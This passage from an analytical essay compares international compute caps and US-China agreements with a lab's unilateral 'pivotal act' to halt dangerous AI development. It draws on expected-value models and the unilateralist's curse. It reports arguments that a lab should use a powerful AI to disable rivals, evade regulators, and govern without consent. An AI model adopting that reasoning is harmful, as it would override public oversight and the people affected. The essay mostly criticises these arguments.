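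He therefore prefers preparations that would be useful under any plan. The United States could start a registry of AI chips and develop equipment that restricts a data centre to running approved models. Installing and auditing this equipment would require a few thousand trained people. An initial agreement could cover only transparency about AI progress and verification of large data centres, without restricting either country's development.

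### AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a long scenario of how Plan A might work. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains that several alarming AI releases convince the American government that it has lost control. Its analysts warn that China will carry on if the United States slows down alone, so the two countries create a joint system of regulation.

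According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group were "not exactly de-growthers".

Plan A also differs from a compute cap. Readers of the scenario describe it as allowing compute to grow while governments hold back improvements in algorithms. One person who worked on it would rather heavily restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms keep improving, but more slowly. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The scenario also includes Plan S, a much longer halt, which one of the scenario's authors said might be even better than Plan A.

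Another reader thought Plan A did too little to stop researchers from sharing ideas. If someone published a far more efficient way to train AI, people could build a dangerous system on modest hardware. He wanted to limit such knowledge to researchers with security clearances, and to station Chinese experts in American labs and American experts in Chinese ones. A participant replied that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough and each could secretly use it. The author who answered him added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

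As long as the agreement works, Plan A prevents either country from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If the agreement broke down, both would have far more compute than under MIRI's draft, and the one that moved first might get ahead before the other could respond.

### How often treaties achieve their aims

In a review of 224 studies, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except for those on trade and finance. In other fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed likely to improve the results.

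This supports the emphasis on enforcement in MIRI's draft. Members of a trade agreement can punish a country that cheats by withdrawing the agreement's benefits. Members of an AI agreement could similarly refuse to supply chips to a country that cheats, at least while a few firms dominate production. But an average across human rights, environmental and security treaties is weak evidence of whether one unusual agreement would succeed. Governments also tend to join treaties they already expect to obey, which can make a treaty look more effective than it is.

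Arms control offers some better precedents. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of large warships. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to give up more than 4,000 nuclear warheads, and hundreds of inspections took place in the first few years. In both treaties, rivals accepted limits below what they already had, as they would under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues say that such cases show only that similar measures are feasible. The naval limits collapsed when Japan abandoned them in the 1930s.

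### The nuclear non-proliferation regime

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, is the treaty most like a worldwide compute cap. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with inspectors, over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Yudkowsky regards this system as proof that bitter enemies can cooperate against a shared danger, since both the United States and the Soviet Union supported it.

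India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Four exceptions in more than fifty years is a good record for a security treaty, although many members might never have tried to build a bomb even without it. The same record would not be good enough for AI if a single uncontrolled system could destroy the world. Scher and colleagues therefore ask more of members than the nuclear treaty does. Members would have to help prevent dangerous AI development in countries outside the agreement, or at least not obstruct others who do.

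The nuclear treaty also let five countries keep their weapons. MIRI's draft would hold the United States and China to the same training limits as everyone else. Other countries would find this fairer, but the two whose consent matters most would have to give up more.

Taiwan poses a special difficulty for an AI agreement because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not accept it as a state. Although Taiwan is not a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an arrangement that also involves the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

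### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI but have not agreed to limit its training. Their first formal talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, ended without a joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The nuclear statement covers only one use of AI and gives neither country a way to check on the other. Even the modest first deal that Marsh recommends would go further, because each country would have to let the other verify its largest data centres.

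## Comparing the chances and the costs of the routes

Governments are a long way from agreeing to a compute cap. In the discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Wentworth claims that a unilateral act is several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, which would make a lab's chance at least a hundred times that of governments. His critics think the act would be no easier than convincing governments. They disagree so much partly because they are comparing different things.

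### What each side compares

Wentworth compares the chance that a lab could stop dangerous AI development with the chance that the major governments would jointly do the same. He counts only complete success, so a treaty that removed a third of the danger would be a failure by his standard.

The commenter who raised the rebuilding problem also takes into account everything the lab would have to do after the act. Critch takes into account the years before it as well, because a lab must first build an organisation willing to carry out the act.

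One participant thought that most defenders of pivotal acts expect such an act to fail but consider regulation even less likely to work. Another pointed out that most organisations don't worry about extinction from AI, so telling a worried lab that the problem is the United Nations' job is useless if nobody can make the United Nations care. This participant wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to pivotal acts as long as nobody has named one that a lab could carry out.

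### A simple comparison

To put both routes on one scale, let 1 stand for removing the whole risk of an AI catastrophe. The value of the unilateral route is then

U = g × s × l × r − h

where g is the chance that the lab gains enough power, s is the chance that its use of that power succeeds, l is the chance that it stays within the limited purpose, r is the share of the risk this removes, and h is the harm done by trying. The value of the conventional route is

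C = a × q

where a is the chance that governments adopt a rule and enforce it, and q is the share of the risk that the rule removes.

All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the lab has a 5 per cent chance of gaining the power, a 50 per cent chance of using it successfully and a 40 per cent chance of staying within its limits. Suppose also, in the lab's favour, that success removes the whole risk and that trying does no harm. Then U is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.01. If governments have a 10 per cent chance of enforcing a rule that removes 30 per cent of the risk, C is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is three times U.

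| Change to the example | U | C | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.03 | Conventional |
| The lab's chance of gaining the power is 20%, not 5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | Unilateral |
| Once it has the power, the lab is certain to succeed and stay within its limits | 0.05 | 0.03 | Unilateral |
| Governments' chance of enforcing a rule is 2%, not 10% | 0.01 | 0.006 | Unilateral |
| The rule removes only 5% of the risk | 0.01 | 0.005 | Unilateral |
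| Trying to gain the power does harm of 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | Conventional |

Several plausible changes reverse the result, but a hundredfold advantage is much harder to get. Since U cannot exceed 1, C would have to be 0.01 or less even if the lab were certain to succeed. With U at 0.01, C would have to be 0.0001. For a rule that removes 30 per cent of the risk, a C of 0.0001 means governments have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of enforcing it. Wentworth's claim therefore depends less on the lab's prospects than on politics being almost hopeless. The lack of a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research is a reason for pessimism, but one case cannot justify a figure that low.

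### Why the result is fragile

Nobody has good evidence for g, because no lab has ever gained this kind of power. The value of g could be 30 per cent or 0.01 per cent. There is some evidence for a, because researchers can count how often threats, lobbying campaigns and treaties have worked, though hardly any of those cases involved a demand as large as a compute cap.

The example also splits the unilateral route into more steps, and multiplying more guesses gives a smaller product. The chance of an enforced rule could be split too, for instance into a 30 per cent chance that the United States adopts a cap, a 30 per cent chance that China then joins, and a 50 per cent chance that they enforce it for long enough. The chance of an enforced rule is then 4.5 per cent, and C falls to 0.0135.

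Governments might not stay within their limits either. A participant in another online discussion argued that a regime that could permanently prevent unauthorised AI would have to be far more stable than any state so far, and that its rulers could use the same surveillance to prevent rebellion. Courts, elections and rival governments make this less likely than abuse by a lab that nobody can resist. But even with a 70 per cent chance that the regime stays within its limits, C is only about 0.0095, which puts the lab's route slightly ahead.

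On the other hand, the conventional route can succeed in part. The original 0.03 could be the total of several possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | Share of the risk removed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide cap, enforced | 2% | 70% | 0.014 |
| Limits in the United States and China only | 5% | 20% | 0.010 |
| Audits and incident reports | 30% | 2% | 0.006 |
| Nothing useful | 63% | 0 | 0 |

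More than half of the total comes from outcomes short of a worldwide cap, which Wentworth's comparison leaves out. Yudkowsky would give these outcomes little value, because he thinks one unrestricted developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. They help only if someone uses the extra time they provide to make progress on alignment or negotiate a stronger rule. Partial success is less useful with a pivotal act. A lab that disabled half the world's large data centres would gain a short delay, but it would also reveal itself and give every government a reason to stop it.

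### How bad the failures are

A failed campaign for a law wastes time and may falsely reassure people, but otherwise changes little. A failed pivotal act could start a war or release a misaligned AI, and even a successful one could leave a few people in permanent control.

In the example, the chance that the lab gains the power but fails when using it is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The chance that it succeeds and then goes beyond its limited purpose is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.015, which is higher than the 0.01 chance that everything goes well. Suppose a failed attempt does harm of 0.2 on the same scale and unlimited rule by the lab does harm of 0.5. The expected harm is then 0.005 + 0.0075 = 0.0125, and U falls to −0.0025, so the lab would do better not to try.

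How much these failures matter depends on how likely a catastrophe is anyway. Let D be the chance of one if nobody does anything. An attempt that has a chance w of removing the whole danger and a chance f of destroying everything is better than doing nothing only if

w × D > f × (1 − D)

If D is 90 per cent, the attempt can be almost nine times as likely to destroy everything as to save it and still be better than doing nothing. If D is 10 per cent, it has to be more than nine times as likely to save everything as to destroy it. Yudkowsky thinks humanity is very likely to die without a drastic change of course, so he can consistently accept a plan that would be reckless for someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent. But this condition compares the attempt only with doing nothing, so a pessimist would also have to show that it is better than conventional policy influence.

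### Where extra effort helps most

The choice of route also depends on how much difference extra work would make. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, suggests concentrating on scenarios where the chance of success, p, is close to 50 per cent, because he estimates that the effect of extra work is proportional to p × (1 − p). He applies this to possible futures, but it is also a rough guide to routes. The product is about 0.01 for a successful, limited pivotal act, which has a 1 per cent chance, and 0.09 for an enforced rule, which has a 10 per cent chance. The same amount of work would therefore raise the chance of the rule about nine times as much. Because the rule removes only 30 per cent of the risk, the gain in safety would be about 2.7 times as large.

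The formula assumes that the probability of success rises along a particular S-shaped curve, and Stein-Perlman says he is unsure of the chances of success in different futures. He also recommends favouring neglected scenarios. This slightly supports the unilateral route, since thousands of people already lobby on AI, but that route may be neglected simply because few people think a pivotal act is feasible or acceptable.

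### How one route affects the other

A lab that pursues both routes cannot simply add their chances together, because preparing to use force would make governments and competitors trust the lab less. They might also come to distrust anyone else who gives the same warnings about AI. If this distrust reduced the chance of an enforced rule from 10 to 6 per cent, C would fall from 0.03 to 0.018. That loss of 0.012 would be larger than the 0.01 that the plan for a pivotal act adds.

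Fear could also speed up regulation, because a government that discovered such a plan would have a strong reason to restrict every lab. But it might instead take over the technology and continue the work itself, which would not reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

Successful regulation would remove the chance to carry out a pivotal act, because a cap that applied to every lab would stop the lab planning the act from training the AI it needed. One participant in an online discussion thought this made the choice simple, because people able to handle the danger would already have made sure that no single lab could act. If a lab could still act, then in this participant's view everyone else had failed to coordinate, and the lab should choose the least bad option left.

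A lab could not improvise a pivotal act after politics failed. It would have to spend years recruiting people, training the AI and keeping the project away from regulators while politics still had a chance. During that time it would have to oppose the cap, evade it or ask for an exemption, so even a pivotal act meant only as a fallback could do harm before politics had failed.

### Trading technical ability for political ability

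Another participant in the discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* thought technical and political ability could partly substitute for each other. At the extremes, someone who could build an aligned and overwhelmingly powerful AI in a basement would need nobody's agreement, and a leader who already ruled the world would not need such an AI. Neither case is realistic, so any workable plan needs both abilities, and a plan with less of one needs more of the other. Critch welcomed this idea because the debate had presented the two as alternatives.

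A lab with American and Chinese support for a compute cap could leave most of the enforcement to inspectors, so it would need a much less capable AI than a lab acting alone. The same participant noted that weaker, less general AI systems are safer to align and test. Political support therefore also reduces the danger from the AI, which should matter most to people who think alignment is very hard.

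Political and technical ability can only partly substitute for each other. No amount of political support would reveal a hidden cluster that inspectors lack the tools to find. A lab that builds up its technical ability can also lose political ability, because other people become afraid of it.

The participant expected sudden shocks to change officials' priorities without making them wiser. When COVID-19 arrived, someone who already knew the staff of the American drug regulator and had factories and trial designs ready would have found it much easier to get a vaccine approved quickly. For AI, the equivalent preparations would be a drafted law, a working chip registry and tested inspection equipment. These would do little while governments were uninterested, but after a frightening incident they could considerably raise the chance of an enforced rule.

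### Acting if the opportunity arises

People who reject planning for a pivotal act still have to decide what a lab should do if it finds that it can perform one. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the idea that a responsible team should then go ahead. He argued that if a lab discovers this ability, other labs are probably close behind, AI is probably improving very fast, and existing regulation has proved insufficient, because it did not stop this lab. In his view, waiting is then more dangerous than it seemed, and perhaps the lab should act.

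Others questioned how much the lab would learn. One reader replied that a sensible team would have drawn most of these conclusions long before its AI was ready. The reader added that if the AI only needed to exploit ordinary software flaws, and took a month to find them, its success would not show that AI was improving especially fast.

Another participant wanted labs to take the option seriously much earlier, because refusing to think about it would mean giving up on every future in which early AI is that powerful. The participant noted that nuclear deterrence was also an extreme and novel strategy when nuclear weapons were new. The comparison supports thinking about strange strategies, but it is a poor argument for a pivotal act, because deterrence relied on both sides keeping the ability to retaliate, while a pivotal act would have to leave nobody able to resist.

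Alexander saw the danger that a team might act before it was sure its AI was aligned. He thought this called for a normal cost-benefit analysis, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased in doing it. There is reason to expect too many pivotal acts even if no team is biased.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who could each take the same step alone, with effects on everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each estimates the value of the step with some random error. Whoever has the highest estimate is the most likely to act, and the highest estimate in a group is usually too high. The more people are able to act, the more likely one of them is to do so by mistake. In 1859 many people could have introduced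 wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, did so because he thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose a pivotal act would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1, and that labs' errors in estimating this value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each lab then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the act is worth doing. The chance that at least one lab makes this mistake grows with the number of labs, just as the chance of a catastrophe grows with the number of developers.

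| Labs able to act | At least one wrongly favours acting | A majority wrongly favours acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | Under 1% |

Alexander's argument makes this problem worse. If other labs are close behind, several of them will soon face the same decision, and the most optimistic one will decide for everybody by acting. If some of them could already have acted and chose not to, the lab should also treat their restraint as evidence that its own judgment is mistaken.

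A careful lab could correct for the curse without consulting anyone by estimating the act's value on the assumption that every other lab's estimate is lower. In a version of the model where the true value is also uncertain, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should act only if its own estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. This caution has less of a downside than it seems to, because one of the labs will probably still go ahead if the act is a good idea.

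Unlike the labs in the model, real labs read the same research and run similar tests, so they often make the same mistakes. This makes it less likely that only one lab will be too optimistic, but it also makes a majority's judgement less reliable. The model also leaves out labs' commercial and personal reasons to favour their own plans.

The same kind of error that makes a pivotal act too easy to start makes an agreement that needs unanimous consent too hard to adopt, because one mistaken party can block a good proposal. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. If a compute cap had a true value of +1 and governments made errors of the same size, two governments that both had to approve it would wrongly reject it 29 per cent of the time, and five would do so 58 per cent.

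### Whether the curse is really a curse

History offers many examples of people who were right to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* mentions Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false in 1983. It argues that punishment, group loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so a general rule in favour of conformity would do more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues admit such a rule might not have improved history overall. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them probably thought he should not. But they suspect people remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures.

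Several readers answered that new technologies increasingly have irreversible worldwide effects. This is a good reason to treat a pivotal act differently from a leak, because a pivotal act is meant to be permanent. Petrov's case also supports caution as much as independence, because he helped prevent an irreversible action.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects can safely pass it on, because many later tests can catch them. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he thinks future AI fits all three descriptions. Governments have introduced some AI rules since he wrote, but no later test would catch the mistake of a lab that kept its plan secret until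 it acted.

### Who has the right to decide

A majority vote among the labs would prevent many mistakes, but it would leave the decision to a few companies. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three agents able to act are in favour of acting, while almost all of the millions of people affected are against it. Counting only the agents who can act seems wrong in that case. It also biases the vote, because some people who thought the action was a bad idea never prepared for it and so can't take it. A vote among labs with extremely powerful AI would exclude everyone who had refused, for safety reasons, to build it.

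Critch originally wrote in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* about evidence that could support "legitimate" global regulation. A reader objected that this word conflates separate complaints. Someone who calls a home-made COVID-19 test illegitimate might mean that it doesn't work, that it has side effects or that the regulator hasn't approved it. Critch agreed and changed the wording to regulation supported by "a broader base of consensual actors".

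A lab might be right that its pivotal act would work, but the act would have other problems that better technology cannot fix. The lab would be breaking the law, the people affected would not have agreed, and they would have no way to remove the lab from power if it governed badly.

One defender of pivotal acts answered with a thought experiment about a harmless virus that makes everyone who catches it immune to all other viruses. Official approval and distribution would take at least a decade, during which a great many people would die of diseases the virus could have prevented. The defender thought someone who had such a virus should obviously release it.

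This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks consent matters more than any number of lives. But it assumes that the virus works as claimed, which removes the uncertainty behind the unilateralist's curse. A compute cap also needs an enforcer to keep revising the threshold and punishing violations, whereas nobody has to stay in charge of the virus. People who would have welcomed the virus could therefore still refuse to be governed by the lab.

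A cap agreed by the United States and China would also bind many people who had no say in it, including the citizens of smaller countries and most people in China. However, the two governments could amend the agreement or leave it, and American voters could replace their own, whereas nobody outside the lab could revoke a pivotal act.
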